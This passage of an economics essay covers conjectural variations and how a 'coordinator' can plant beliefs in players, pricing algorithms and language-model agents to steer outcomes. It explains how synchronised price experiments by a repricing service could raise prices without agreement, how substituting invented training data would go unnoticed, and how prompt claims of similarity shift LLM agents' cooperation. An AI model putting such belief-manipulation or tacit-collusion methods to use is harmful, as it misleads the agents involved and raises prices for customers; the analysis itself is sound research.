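Suppose the players start at the Nash equilibrium and repeatedly correct their beliefs to match the reaction they would really get. After n corrections, the believed slope is −n/(n + 1), and each player takes (n + 1)/(2n + 3) of the resource.

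| Corrections | Believed slope | Real reaction slope | Each takes | Left over | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −2.197 |
| 1 | −1/2 | −2/3 | 0.400 | 0.200 | −2.526 |
| 2 | −2/3 | −3/4 | 0.429 | 0.143 | −2.793 |
| 3 | −3/4 | −4/5 | 0.444 | 0.111 | −3.008 |
| 10 | −10/11 | −11/12 | 0.478 | 0.043 | −3.873 |

More accurate beliefs make both players worse off at every step. A coordinator that insisted on accurate beliefs would lead the players towards depleting the fishing ground.

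Morri and colleagues offer a weaker test, second-order consistency, as an optional addition to their design procedure. It requires the conjectured slope to equal the slope of the rival's ordinary best-response function. In the commons game that function is (K − x₁)/2, with a slope of −1/2. Players who conjecture that slope take 0.4K each and do worse than at Nash, as the table's second row shows. Their belief isn't true either, because it describes a rival who expects no reaction, and the coordinator has made the rival expect one. The condition also leaves the coordinator no choice of target. With both slopes fixed at −1/2, the two conditions for a best action have only one solution, 0.4K each.

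True beliefs can also help, as they do in Olsder's game, where each player responds to an increase with an increase. The next table uses the payoffs as printed, with the coefficient of 24.

| Beliefs | Player 1's slope | Player 2's slope | x₁ | x₂ | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash: no reaction | 0 | 0 | 122.7 | 60.0 | 23,739 |
| Slope of the ordinary best response | 0.24 | 0.84 | 140.9 | 68.0 | 33,834 |
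| Consistent | 0.33 | 1.17 | 154.7 | 74.6 | 40,878 |
| Designed for the welfare optimum | 0.52 | 1.92 | 250.4 | 125.6 | 65,757 |

The published consistent equilibrium, at 164.4 and 81, is correct if the coefficient is 25, as are the other published points. The consistent beliefs capture about two fifths of the possible gain over Nash. The designed beliefs are false, but much closer to the truth than in the commons game. Players who believe the slopes are 0.52 and 1.92 would face real reactions of about 0.45 and 1.49, so a player who experimented would see its rival move in the expected direction, but somewhat less than expected. In the commons game, the rival would move in the opposite direction to the one the player expected.

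### Why an efficient target cannot have true beliefs and stable reactions

The outcome of Olsder's game also falls short of the optimum when beliefs are true, for a general reason. The slopes b₁ and b₂ that support an efficient target multiply to 1, because both conjectures follow the tangent shared by the players' equal-payoff curves. This holds whenever both players could slightly raise or lower their actions and each player's action affects the other's payoff.

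Let r₂ be the slope of player 2's actual reaction to player 1, and r₁ the slope of player 1's actual reaction to player 2. If player 1 slips by a small amount e, player 2 moves by r₂e, and player 1 then moves by r₁r₂e. The slip dies out only if |r₁r₂| < 1. If both beliefs are true, then b₁ = r₂ and b₂ = r₁, and the product is exactly 1, so the slip never dies out.

Suppose two fishers, players 1 and 2, really do match each other. Both take 0.25, and both are right about how the other would react. Then player 1 takes 0.30 by mistake. Player 2 follows, player 1 sees this and stays at 0.30, and nothing brings them back to 0.25.

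If the conjectures are true, both reaction curves also run along the shared tangent. Reaction curves ordinarily cross, and the crossing determines the outcome. Here they coincide near the target, so to a first approximation every point on that stretch of the tangent is an equilibrium.

By itself, this matters little to a coordinator, because the argument applies to exactly efficient targets in smooth games where two players each choose one number. In the commons game, a coordinator could aim for 0.26 each instead of 0.25, and each player would receive −2.081 instead of −2.079. The believed slopes that support this target are 0.846, and their product is 0.716, so slips would shrink by more than a quarter in each round if the players really reacted that way. But players who believe their rival's slope is 0.846 and maximise their own payoffs actually react with a slope of −0.35.

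The argument also does not rule out one of the beliefs being true. If player 2 really matches player 1 while player 1 never reacts, the product is zero and the target is stable. In that case, only player 2's belief is false. Commitments that bind one player can create such a reaction.

The problem is harder in larger groups. In a ten-player commons game, the slopes that a player assigns to its nine rivals must add up to nine to support the optimum. If those beliefs were true and every player deviated by 0.001, each would respond to the others with a change of 0.009, and then of 0.081.

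### When consistent beliefs exist

Calderone and colleagues work out consistent conjectures for two-player games in which each player minimises a quadratic cost. With one action each, three numbers describe the parts of a player's cost that matter for slopes. A measures how sharply the cost curves in the player's own action, B how strongly the two actions interact, and D how sharply the cost curves in the rival's action. A player that holds a slope L really reacts with slope

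−(B + DL)/(A + BL).

Setting each player's believed slope equal to the slope of the other's actual reaction gives two equations in two unknowns. When each player chooses several numbers, the slopes become matrices and the equations become the coupled Riccati equations. A consistent equilibrium exists if these equations have a solution at which the cost each player expects, given its belief, curves upwards in its own action, so that the point where the cost is flat is a minimum.

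Calderone and colleagues show how to compute the solutions from the eigenvectors of a single matrix built from the two players' costs. When each player chooses a single number, there are generally two solutions, and players who keep correcting their beliefs move toward one and away from the other. In Olsder's game, the two pairs of slopes are (1/3, 7/6) and (6/7, 3). At the second pair, the payoff player 1 imagines curves upward, so player 1 has no best action.

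The product of slopes determines which pair of beliefs the corrections converge to. Olsder's game and the water duopoly both have D = 0, so each full round of corrections multiplies a small error in a belief by the square of the product. In Olsder's game, this factor is about 0.15 for the pair (1/3, 7/6), so errors shrink fast, and about 6.6 for the other pair, so errors grow. In the water duopoly, which has the same best responses as the commons game, the two solutions merge at −1 and the factor is 1, which is why the corrections in the first table approach −1 so slowly. The imagined payoff at that solution is also completely flat, so by the strict definition the commons game has no consistent equilibrium.

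Sometimes the equations have no real solution. Suppose each litre the other owner sells lowers an owner's price 1.5 times as much as each litre the owner sells. Starting from a slope of zero, repeated correction gives −0.75, −1.71, 2.63 and so on, without converging. Calderone and colleagues find the same kind of oscillation in larger games when the important eigenvalues come in complex pairs. Morri and colleagues also note, in their work on Stackelberg games, that duopolies with quadratic marginal costs may have no consistent conjectures that are polynomial or symmetric.

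Where a stable solution exists, players can reach it by correcting their beliefs. Calderone and colleagues simulated a game in which one player chose two numbers and the other three. The players started at Nash, corrected their conjectures 20 times and converged to the consistent equilibrium, although each predicted the other's actions wrongly until they got there. Both ended with lower costs than at Nash, which the theory does not guarantee. The players also converged in all five random games with 50 and 60 actions. But each player's own cost curved steeply in those games (A was 13, and the entries of B lay between −1 and 1), so the games are weak evidence about tightly coupled games such as the commons.

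### Whether there is any reaction to be right about

Critics of consistency start from the standard objection that players in a one-shot game have no chance to react, and ask how a belief about their reactions could then be correct. Makowski (1987), in *Are 'Rational Conjectures' Rational?*, argued that the concept depends on an "invisible, nonoptimizing" deus ex machina and so doesn't suit competition among firms that optimise. He also rejected the common claim that Bertrand conjectures are locally rational. Such conjectures lead sellers to price at cost, as a slope of −1 does. Two years earlier, Andrew Daughety had complained that no model of this kind explained where a conjecture came from. Lindh (1992) also criticised consistency in *The inconsistency of consistent conjectures*, subtitled "Coming back to Cournot".

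Consistency was also meant to answer the old complaint that conjectures can support any outcome, but it does so only under a narrow definition. Bresnahan broadened his definition in 1983, and *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) showed that every outcome satisfies the broader version. Possajennikov (2004), in *Evolutionary Stability of Constant Consistent Conjectures*, restricts players to conjectures with a constant slope, because conjectures that can vary with the actions can support many outcomes while still matching real reactions at the equilibrium. A coordinator might welcome the wider choice of outcomes, but if the reactions are smooth and the target is efficient, the product of the slopes is still 1 and slips still do not die out.

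The main defence treats the one-shot game as a summary of a longer one. Cabral's *Conjectural variations as a reduced form* (1995) studies firms that compete in every period for ever and punish a deviation by holding the deviator to the lowest profit they can force on it. In Müller and Normann's summary of the result, for any linear oligopoly and any rate at which firms discount the future, some conjectural slope gives the same output as the best equilibrium of the repeated game. An economist can then use that slope in the one-shot game instead of solving the repeated one.

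In the water duopoly, for example, suppose that both owners sell 1/4 in each period, and that if either sells more, both go back to 1/3 permanently. An owner who cheats earns about 0.141 once and 0.111 in each later period, instead of 0.125 every period. Cheating is unprofitable if the owner values each period at least 9/17, or about 53%, as much as the one before. An observer who saw only the sales of 1/4 could describe both owners as holding b = 1, the belief that the other would match any increase unit for unit. In fact, each would respond to any increase by selling exactly 1/3.

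So repeated play can justify the outcome without justifying the belief, and Müller and Normann make this criticism of the whole approach. But even if a coordinator states a false slope, players who meet repeatedly can still have a good reason for restraint, as long as they face real punishment for deviating. The slope is then shorthand for that punishment, and without it the slope gives them no good reason to hold back.

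### Conjectures that spread because they pay

Other economists asked which conjectures would survive, rather than whether a rational player would hold them. Dixon and Somma (2003), in *The evolution of consistent conjectures*, imagine a large population of firms that meet in random pairs. Each firm has a fixed conjecture between −1 and 1, and each pair reaches the equilibrium that its two conjectures imply. Conjectures that earn higher actual profits become more common. This could happen because firms copy successful rivals, managers change jobs or unsuccessful firms go bankrupt.

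With linear demand and a production cost of (c/2)q² for an output of q, the surviving conjectures are all close to the consistent one, and letting firms choose from more finely spaced slopes can bring them as close as one likes. No firm in the model has to reason about its rival's beliefs or even try to be accurate.

Possajennikov generalises the result to a broad class of two-player games and explains it geometrically. Player 2's conjecture fixes player 2's reaction curve. Player 1 can move the equilibrium along that curve by changing its own conjecture, and player 1's real payoff is highest where one of its equal-payoff curves is tangent to the reaction curve. Player 1's conjecture equals the slope of its equal-payoff curve at the equilibrium, so at this best point the conjecture also equals the slope of player 2's real reaction.

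This mechanism is a threat to a coordinator. Suppose every commons player in a population holds b = 1 and receives −2.079. A newcomer with b = −1/3, the true reaction slope, meets one of them. The newcomer takes 1/2 and receives −1.792, while the other player cuts back to 1/6 and receives −2.890. If beliefs spread by payoff, the belief that the coordinator set starts to disappear. Once −1/3 is common, −3/5 does better against it, and the process continues towards −1.

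The commons game is an extreme case because the process has no end point. When c = 0, Dixon and Somma find that no conjecture is evolutionarily stable. A firm that holds the consistent conjecture, a slope of −1, earns nothing against any rival, so a population of such firms could not resist newcomers either. Müller and Normann find that this failure occurs only when marginal cost doesn't rise with output and the two products are perfect substitutes. If the products differ even slightly, the consistent conjecture is stable again. For example, when a rival's output lowers a firm's price by only 90% as much as the firm's own output does, the stable slope is about −0.63.

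Adding a cost to the water duopoly gives a well-behaved case. With c = 0.5, the consistent slope is −0.5 and each owner sells 1/3. Each earns 0.083, compared with 0.102 at Nash and 0.111 at the owners' optimum. Selection still makes both worse off than at Nash, because a negative conjecture commits an owner to higher output and its rival responds by producing less.

In price competition, selection helps the sellers. Possajennikov considers two firms that sell similar products and have no costs. If firm 1 sells 1 − p₁ + 0.5p₂ and firm 2 sells 1 − p₂ + 0.5p₁, the consistent slope is about 0.27. Each firm then charges 0.73, compared with 0.67 at Nash and 1 for a cartel. Each firm really does raise its price when the other does, so a coordinator that wanted higher prices could rely on part of the belief to sustain itself, though customers would pay more.

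All these models assume that the players adjust to each other's conjectures. In Possajennikov's model and in Müller and Normann's, the players observe those conjectures directly. The newcomer with b = −1/3 gains because the other player gives way. If a rival holds a whole line and ignores what the newcomer does, the rival's real reaction is zero, and a belief other than −1/3 would do best.

### A laboratory test

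In *An Experimental Test of the Consistent-Conjectures Hypothesis* (1982, published in a journal in 1985), Holt tested the theory on students in a laboratory. The experiment uses a duopoly with a price of 12 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 and no production cost. This is the water duopoly on a larger scale, and its three standard outcomes match those of the commons game with K = 24.

| Outcome | Each produces | Total output | Profit per period |
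|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 6 | 12 | 81 cents |
| Nash equilibrium | 8 | 16 | 77 cents |
| Consistent conjectures | 12, if they share equally | 24 | 45 cents |

Holt designed the payoffs to give the consistent prediction a fair chance. In an earlier experiment by Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel, players at the predicted output would have earned nothing, and they could guarantee themselves a profit by producing less. Holt added 45 cents to every payoff so that the predicted output would pay about $6 an hour, and allowed outputs high enough that no choice could guarantee more than 45 cents. Holt also kept words such as "competitor" out of the instructions.

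Twenty-four economics students at the University of Minnesota played in 12 pairs. The two members of each pair were in separate rooms and had a table of profits for every combination of outputs. Each pair played at least seven periods, and from then on a die roll after each period gave a one-in-six chance of stopping. The first market lasted 13 periods. Holt then paired 16 of the students with new partners for a second market, which lasted nine.

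In the final periods, mean and median total output lay between 14 and 16, and no pair produced more than 21. Several pairs colluded perfectly without communicating. In the second market, only one pair often had a total output closer to 24 than to 16, and other bursts of high output mostly looked like attempts to punish a partner who would not cut back. Holt calculated that the final outputs in the second market favoured a median of 16 over any median above 21 by a factor of more than 70.

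Holt also ran single-period markets to remove the prospect of future reactions. Twelve experienced students played ten paid rounds, each with a different partner. By the seventh round two thirds of them chose 9, and in the last round seven of the 12 chose the Nash output of 8. Nobody colluded in the later rounds. Some students had accepted a penny less to hold down the other's profit, but Holt showed that such rivalry would leave the consistent slope at −1, so it could not reconcile the prediction with the results.

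The experiment is strong evidence against consistency as a forecast for this game, but the game is the exceptional one in which the evolutionary models have no stable conjecture. Older data from other games fit consistency better. In Fouraker and Siegel's markets with three sellers, median output was 58, close to the consistent prediction of 60 and well above the Nash outputs of 45 or 48. In a pricing experiment by Trenery Dolbear, Lester Lave and others, pairs charged 19.5 on average, where consistency predicts 19.2, Nash 17 or 18, and collusion 23. Holt considered the gap between the consistent and Nash prices too small for a proper test.

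The difference between Holt's two designs matters more to a coordinator than the failed prediction. Students who would meet the same partner again sometimes held back to 6, as if they expected their partner to do the same. This restraint disappeared when partners changed every round.

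## Setting beliefs through the data that learning agents see

Unlike Holt's students, who knew that someone else was choosing an output, many pricing algorithms contain no model of a rival. They record their own prices and sales, fit a line to the data and use the line to set a price. A coordinator can't give such an algorithm a belief about its rivals, because the algorithm has nowhere to store one. Its price can still end up where a seller with a conjecture about rivals' reactions would set it. The slope of that implied conjecture depends on whether the sellers try out price changes at the same time.

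### How price experiments produce a conjecture

Light and Wang, in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, study an algorithm they call Linear Demand Learning. Each seller has a current price and works in batches of many periods. In each batch, the seller does the following:

1. It charges its current price plus a small random change in each period, and records its sales.
2. It fits a straight line that relates its sales to its own price and to any rival prices it can see.
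3. It computes the price that would maximise its revenue if the line were correct and the visible rivals kept their average prices, and moves part of the way there.

Later batches are longer and use smaller trial changes.

Suppose two sellers have no costs and can't see each other's prices. Each sells 100 − 3p + q units, where p is its own price and q is its rival's. Both currently charge 20 and try prices of 19 and 21.

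If the sellers choose their trial prices independently, the rival's price averages 20 whatever seller 1 does. Seller 1 sells an average of 57 units at 21 and 63 at 19, so it correctly infers that raising its price by one reduces its sales by three. Its fitted demand line is 120 − 3p, which gives the highest revenue at a price of 20, so it stays at that price.

Now suppose that both sellers always try 21 in the same periods and 19 in the same periods. Seller 1 sells 58 units at 21 and 62 at 19, because when it loses customers by charging more, it gains some from its rival, which is also charging more. It therefore estimates that it loses only two sales each time it raises its price by 1. Its fitted line is 100 − 2p, for which the best price is 25.

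Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. The seller attributes the whole effect to its own price, but part of it comes from its rival's price, which the seller can't see. A seller who knew the true demand but believed its rival would match any price change would also expect to lose two sales for each unit it raised its price. The regression therefore leads to the same price as a conjectural slope of 1.

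For other schedules, let r be the experimentation correlation, which measures how far the two sellers' trial changes move together. If the changes are equally large, each seller finds a slope of −(3 − r). Prices stop moving when

100 − 2p = (3 − r)p, or p = 100/(5 − r).

| Correlation r | Sales lost per unit of price, as fitted | Limit price | Revenue to each | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25 | 1,250 | Highest joint revenue |
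| 0.5 | 2.5 | 22.2 | 1,235 | Between Nash and the joint maximum |
| 0 | 3 | 20 | 1,200 | Nash equilibrium |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 1,157 | Below Nash |
| −1 | 4 | 16.7 | 1,111 | Lowest price a schedule can produce |

A coordinator that wants a price of 22 needs r = 5 − 100/22, or about 0.45. With two equally likely trial prices, the sellers must then change their prices in the same direction in about 73% of periods.

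### The conjecture matrix

With more sellers, the implied conjectures form a matrix A, where Aᵢⱼ is the slope of seller i's implied conjecture about seller j. The formula for Aᵢⱼ depends on what seller i can see.

If seller i sees seller j's price, the entry is zero. The fitted line has a separate term for seller j's price, so that price doesn't bias the estimate for seller i's own price.

If seller i sees no rival prices, the entry is the covariance between the two sellers' trial changes divided by the variance of seller i's own trial changes. When all trial changes have the same variance, the entry is the correlation between the two sellers' changes.

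If seller i sees some rivals but not seller j, a regression predicts seller j's trial changes from all the trial changes seller i can see, including its own. The entry is the coefficient on seller i's own changes.

The size of the trial changes therefore matters as well as their timing. In the two-seller market, suppose that the trials are perfectly synchronised but seller 2's changes are one and a half times as large as seller 1's. Seller 1's implied slope is then 1.5 and seller 2's is 2/3. Prices settle at 27.5 for seller 1 and 23.9 for seller 2, with revenues of 1,137 and 1,334. Seller 1 earns less than its Nash revenue of 1,200 because its trial changes were smaller.

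When neither seller sees the other, the two implied slopes multiply to r², whatever the sizes of the changes. The slopes that support an efficient target multiply to 1, so a coordinator can reach an efficient outcome only with perfectly correlated trials. With any independent randomness in the schedule, the sellers earn less joint revenue than they could.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

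Light and Wang prove that if all sellers use the algorithm, their expected distance from the conjectural variations equilibrium for A shrinks to zero. The theorem requires the correlations between trial changes to stabilize. The trial changes must also shrink slowly enough, relative to the growth of the batches, that their effect on sales remains detectable despite the noise.

Convergence also depends on a stability condition. The price that a seller's fitted line recommends must not respond too strongly to current prices, or the sellers could keep overshooting. If demand is linear and the implied conjectures are not negative, each seller i must satisfy

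Σ (1 + 3Aᵢⱼ)bᵢⱼ < 2bᵢᵢ,

where bᵢᵢ is the effect of seller i's price on its own sales, bᵢⱼ is the effect of seller j's price, and the sum runs over all rivals. In the two-seller example this becomes 1 + 3r < 6, which holds for every possible positive correlation. If a rival's price had twice as much effect, the condition would be 2(1 + 3r) < 6, and it would fail for correlations of 2/3 or more. So the guarantee gives out first for close competitors on a tightly shared schedule, who also have the most to gain from higher prices.

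When the condition fails, prices don't necessarily diverge, but they may cycle instead of settling. Light and Wang show that the conjecture matrix still determines which way prices move. In the long run, each seller raises its price when a seller holding the implied conjecture would expect that to increase revenue.

The demand curve doesn't have to be straight either, because a straight line approximates any smooth curve well over a small enough range. In multinomial logit, a standard model of how buyers choose among sellers, the stability condition holds at zero conjectures if all buyers are equally sensitive to each seller's price and every seller's market share is below 60%.

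Learning is slow because large trial price changes make the straight line a worse description of demand, while the effects of small ones are hard to distinguish from random variation in sales. The mean squared price error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T periods, so halving the typical error takes about sixteen times as long. This rate matches the best known for algorithms that reach the Nash equilibrium in comparable games, so the bias does not slow the sellers' learning. A coordinator should set the schedule early, because later batches may last a very long time. The sellers would still respond to a new schedule then, since each update uses only the latest batch, but they may take a long time to do so.

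The mechanism doesn't depend on fitting lines. A seller that can't see some rivals' prices can learn only its average sales at each price it charges, and that average depends on what those rivals were charging at the time. More flexible methods estimate the same average more accurately, so they should lead the seller to a similar conjecture. Light and Wang make this argument for learning rules in general but prove convergence only for the linear one.

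### Shared schedules

Sellers may already change prices on a shared schedule without having agreed to one. Amazon limits how often outside software can look up and update prices, which favors tools that work in batches at regular times. A repricing company's software may send out many clients' changes together, and some tools reset prices at night. Many sellers also change prices at the same time for sales events such as Black Friday.

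Suppose the two sellers use the same repricing service. In half of all periods, chosen at random, the service gives each seller a 90% chance of trying its higher price, and in the other half a 10% chance. Each seller still tries its higher price half the time, so a seller that checked its own experiment would find nothing unusual. But the correlation between the two sellers' trial prices is 0.64, and both prices rise to 22.9.

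A coordinator has much more room to raise prices in this way than to lower them. The variance of the sum of all trial changes can't be negative, so when n sellers make equally large changes, the average correlation between their changes can't fall below −1/(n − 1). Three sellers, for example, can't all move opposite to one another. If each seller's demand is 100 − 3p plus the average of its rivals' prices, and all pairs have the same correlation r, the limit price is again 100/(5 − r). A schedule can then raise the price from 20 to 25 in a group of any size, but it can lower the price only to 16.7 with two sellers, 19.0 with five and 19.6 with eleven.

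Independent trials eliminate the effect. A regulator worried about high prices could therefore ask repricing services to randomise each client's experiments separately, and the regulator would not need to know anything about demand.

### What each seller can see

Publishing everyone's prices also restores the Nash outcome, even if the sellers' experiments remain correlated. The exception is perfect correlation, which the theorem excludes. If the two prices always move together, no regression can separate their effects, and under Light and Wang's rules the sellers then leave their prices unchanged.

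Publishing only some prices can push the market past the Nash equilibrium. In an example from Light and Wang, three small sellers watch one large seller but not each other, and the large seller watches all three. The sellers' trial changes all have a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.1 between any two small sellers and about 0.45 between each small seller and the large one.

The correlation between any two small sellers is 0.1, less than the 0.45 squared, or 0.2, it would be if they were related only through the large seller. Once a small seller's regression accounts for the large seller's price, the remaining covariance with another small seller is therefore −0.1, and the remaining variance of its own changes is 0.8. The implied conjecture is −0.1/0.8 = −1/8, although every pair of sellers is positively correlated.

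With the demand just described, 100 − 3p plus the average of the rivals' prices, the limit prices are as follows.

| Who sees whose prices | Price of each small seller | Price of the large seller |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees any rival's price | 21.0 | 21.8 |
| Small sellers see the large one, which sees everybody | 19.7 | 19.9 |
| Everybody sees everybody | 20 | 20 |

So a coordinator that reveals prices one at a time can't assume each step brings the market closer to the Nash equilibrium. It needs to know how all the sellers' experiments are related, including those of sellers it doesn't plan to influence.

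### Doing it deliberately

Light and Wang take the schedule and the visible prices as given. They considered modelling a platform or seller that chooses them strategically but decided against it. Such a party would need detailed knowledge of demand, how the sellers experiment and which prices each one watches. They also found no rule that works in every market, since watching a rival can raise or lower a seller's revenue. They note that a platform or repricing service that used information across sellers to influence prices would raise separate legal and regulatory questions.

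A coordinator with an exact target needs the slopes of demand to compute r, but one that only wants higher prices needs less information. Light and Wang prove that when higher rival prices make a seller want to charge more, larger conjectures raise equilibrium prices. If the sellers see no rival prices, a service could therefore synchronise its clients' experiments a little more each month and watch how prices change.

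Shared schedules also raise a legal question. Sellers who arrive at 25 through one have exchanged no messages and made no agreement, and their software contains no instruction to collude. The evidence of collusion would be the service's choice of schedule, which the service could have made for innocent technical reasons.

### Why more data does not correct the belief

A seller with perfectly synchronised trials is right that it lost two sales when it charged one unit more, as its data show. It would be wrong only about the effect of changing its price alone. If both sellers charged 25, one that cut its price to 20.8 while its rival stayed at 25 would earn 1,302 instead of 1,250. The shared schedule never produces that observation, so more data from it would make the seller more certain of the wrong slope.

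Levine and Fudenberg's *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) defines a general form of this situation. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in equilibrium. They can be wrong about what would happen after a move that nobody makes, as the conjecture b = 1 is in the commons game. In a Nash equilibrium, those beliefs must be correct too.

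Levine and Fudenberg also claimed that, under a consistency condition and some further conditions on beliefs, a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium. Kamada (2010) disproved this with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*. Restrictions on beliefs that look strict can therefore allow false beliefs that change what players do.

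False beliefs are less likely to last when players experiment. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2003), by the same two economists, examines which false beliefs survive among patient people, who experiment because they will have a long time to use what they learn. Their example comes from the Code of Hammurabi, which required an accused person to leap into a river. If the accused drowned, the accuser took their house, and if the accused survived, the accuser was put to death. The system relied on a false belief that the river drowned the guilty more often than the innocent.

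A ruler could have done without accusers by telling people that lightning strikes criminals. But young people with long lives ahead of them would commit a few crimes to see what happened, and find that lightning struck them no more often than other people. The belief about the river is harder to test because someone has to accuse an innocent person, which in the model is possible only after a crime. Since the law deters most crime, an accuser would seldom get the chance to make a false accusation, and would seldom be able to use what they learned from it.

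The economists conclude that a false belief is more durable when it concerns events at least two steps away from normal behaviour. They prove this for a limited class of games in which players move one after another and each moves at most once. By the same reasoning, "the other fisher will match me" is a less durable belief, because a fisher can test it by taking a little more tomorrow. A coordinator would do better to arrange for the other fisher to really react, for example by complaining, and to make the false belief about what would happen if that fisher didn't complain.

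Synchronised pricing experiments avoid the problem in another way. The sellers constantly test their prices, but every test is part of the schedule that produces the error.

### Where learning starts

If sellers don't keep experimenting, their early data can determine the outcome. Suppose the two sellers fit lines to all their past prices and sales but never make trial price changes. Both charge 10 in the first period and 15 in the second, and each sells 80 units and then 70. Each fits the line 100 − 2p and moves to 25, where the line predicts sales of 50. Because its rival does the same, it does sell 50. The new observation lies on the old line, so both stay at 25 permanently, as they would under a perfectly synchronised schedule.

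Wellman and Hu (1998), in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, found a similar dependence in a simulated exchange economy. Ordinary competitive behaviour there was a conjectural equilibrium, in which all the agents' expectations came true. When Wellman and Hu added an agent that learned a model of how the others would respond to it, the system reliably reached a conjectural equilibrium. Which one it reached depended heavily on that agent's initial belief, because the agent's actions tended to make its expectations come true. With some initial beliefs, the agent did worse than if it had not modelled the others.

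This suggests that a coordinator could supply only the initial belief and let the agents' own learning preserve it, which would take less effort than maintaining a false belief forever. The risk is that learning can preserve a harmful initial belief just as well.

### Learners that form conjectures explicitly

Some algorithms do contain a model of other players, which they train on data. Morri and colleagues designed one, COSTAL, for the leaders in their conjectural Stackelberg games, who move before the follower. In the first stage, COSTAL draws random actions for all the players and computes each player's best response to the others' actions, with some noise added. Each leader then fits a conjecture, which can be a straight line, a polynomial or a small neural network, to these examples. In the second stage, the leaders stop learning about each other, and each adjusts its own action step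 by step to improve the payoff that its conjecture predicts.

Morri and colleagues prove that the second stage converges to a local equilibrium, in which no leader expects to gain from a small change. The proof is fairly simple because fixed conjectures split the game into separate problems, and it holds even if the conjectures are inaccurate.

They tested COSTAL on two games. In the first, two leaders choose positions and the follower places a target halfway between them. Each leader does better when it is near the target and the other leader is far from it. Ordinary gradient learning left both leaders at the same point with a payoff of zero, while COSTAL moved them apart and gave both a positive payoff. The gain is small because, with the published settings, two leaders equally far from the target can get at most about 0.09 each.

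The second test used Olsder's game, this time with the coefficient printed as 25. COSTAL always gave both players higher payoffs than at the Nash equilibrium. When they moved simultaneously, player 1 did even better than it would have as the Stackelberg leader. This happens because each player learns the other's ordinary best response and then acts as if it were the leader, raising its action because it expects the other to follow. By direct calculation, player 1 chooses about 138.5 and player 2 about 65.8, which gives them payoffs of about 22,200 and 11,600, compared with 19,980 and 6,722 at Nash.

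The same training would ruin the commons. With K = 1, each fisher would learn from the examples that when it takes x, the other takes (1 − x)/2. That belief also made both fishers take half of the resource when they computed their own conjectures. If a coordinator replaced the training examples with invented ones in which the other fisher always took the same amount, each would take 1/4. They would do much better than with the true data, and since they stop learning after the first stage, nothing in the algorithm would reveal the substitution.

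Other learners keep revising their beliefs. In *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games*, Li, Hammar and colleagues (2024) consider players with different private information about a changing situation. Each player begins with a list of strategies its opponent might be using and a probability for each. After every observation, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, draws one strategy from the list and plans a few steps ahead against it.

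Li and colleagues prove that such a player's probabilities concentrate on the candidates that best predict what the player observes. This does not guarantee that the player will find the true strategy, which may not be on the list. Even if it is, the player may settle on another, because it has to predict the opponent's moves from its own information and the opponent acts on different information.

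They also show that if play settles, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given the candidates that most closely fit its observations. This result applies only to repeated games in which players see each other's actions and care only about the current round, and they don't prove that play will settle.

They tested the method in a simulated contest between a defender and an attacker, based on measurements from a system of 64 servers and ten kinds of intrusion. The defender didn't know how many servers the attacker had compromised, or whether the attacker was planning one step ahead or two. Its belief settled after about five steps, and its costs were much steadier than those of two standard reinforcement-learning methods. The test shows that the method adapts quickly, but because the defender had only two candidates to consider and one was correct,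 it gives little evidence about learners whose candidates are all wrong.

Li and colleagues suggest that future work could design and influence players' perceptions in order to change their incentives. In their framework, choosing the list of candidate beliefs that a player considers would be a natural way to do this. Suppose a fisher in the commons game considers only two possibilities, that the other will match any change or that it won't react. If the other fisher holds only a slope of 1, it answers a catch of 0.28 with 0.24, as before. This is closer to the 0.25 predicted by no reaction than to the 0.28 predicted by matching, so after enough such tests the fisher will abandon the coordinator's belief that the other matches. If the list instead contains "the other will match me" and "the other will add twice as much as I do", the second predicts 0.31. Matching is now the closer of the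 two, so repeated tests will make the fisher more confident that the other matches its changes.

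## Setting beliefs in language-model agents

A coordinator can give a language-model agent a belief about its rival by writing a sentence in the agent's prompt. The coordinator doesn't need to invent training data, arrange a shared schedule of experiments or control which hypotheses the agent considers. Such a sentence changes the behaviour of most models researchers have tried, sometimes even when the agent has good reason to ignore it. It is less clear how long the belief lasts once the agent sees its rival play.

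### Telling agents how similar they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested nine models on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

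Kundu and colleagues instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that "the other agent's decision-making is X% similar to yours". They defined this as how similarly the two agents reason about the same strategic problem. They also told the model that the other agent had the same information and was pursuing its own points, but they didn't say what it would do. They varied X from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and sampled each decision ten times.

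When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time. The models behaved very differently from one another when the prompt included the similarity scores.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, over several steps |
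| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every score and cooperates slowly more often |

The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

A coordinator that sets a belief in words also can't be sure which belief it has set, because the effect depends on the wording. An earlier version of the prompt contained only "you are X% similar to your opponent", and the models interpreted it in at least three ways: as a general likeness, as a correlation between the two agents' answers, or as the chance that both draw their answers from the same distribution. Even with the final wording, replacing "80% similar" with "20% different" changed some results. Gemma then cooperated only when the difference was zero, and Claude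 always defected. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when they were told only that a score existed and was unavailable.

### A similarity score as a conjecture

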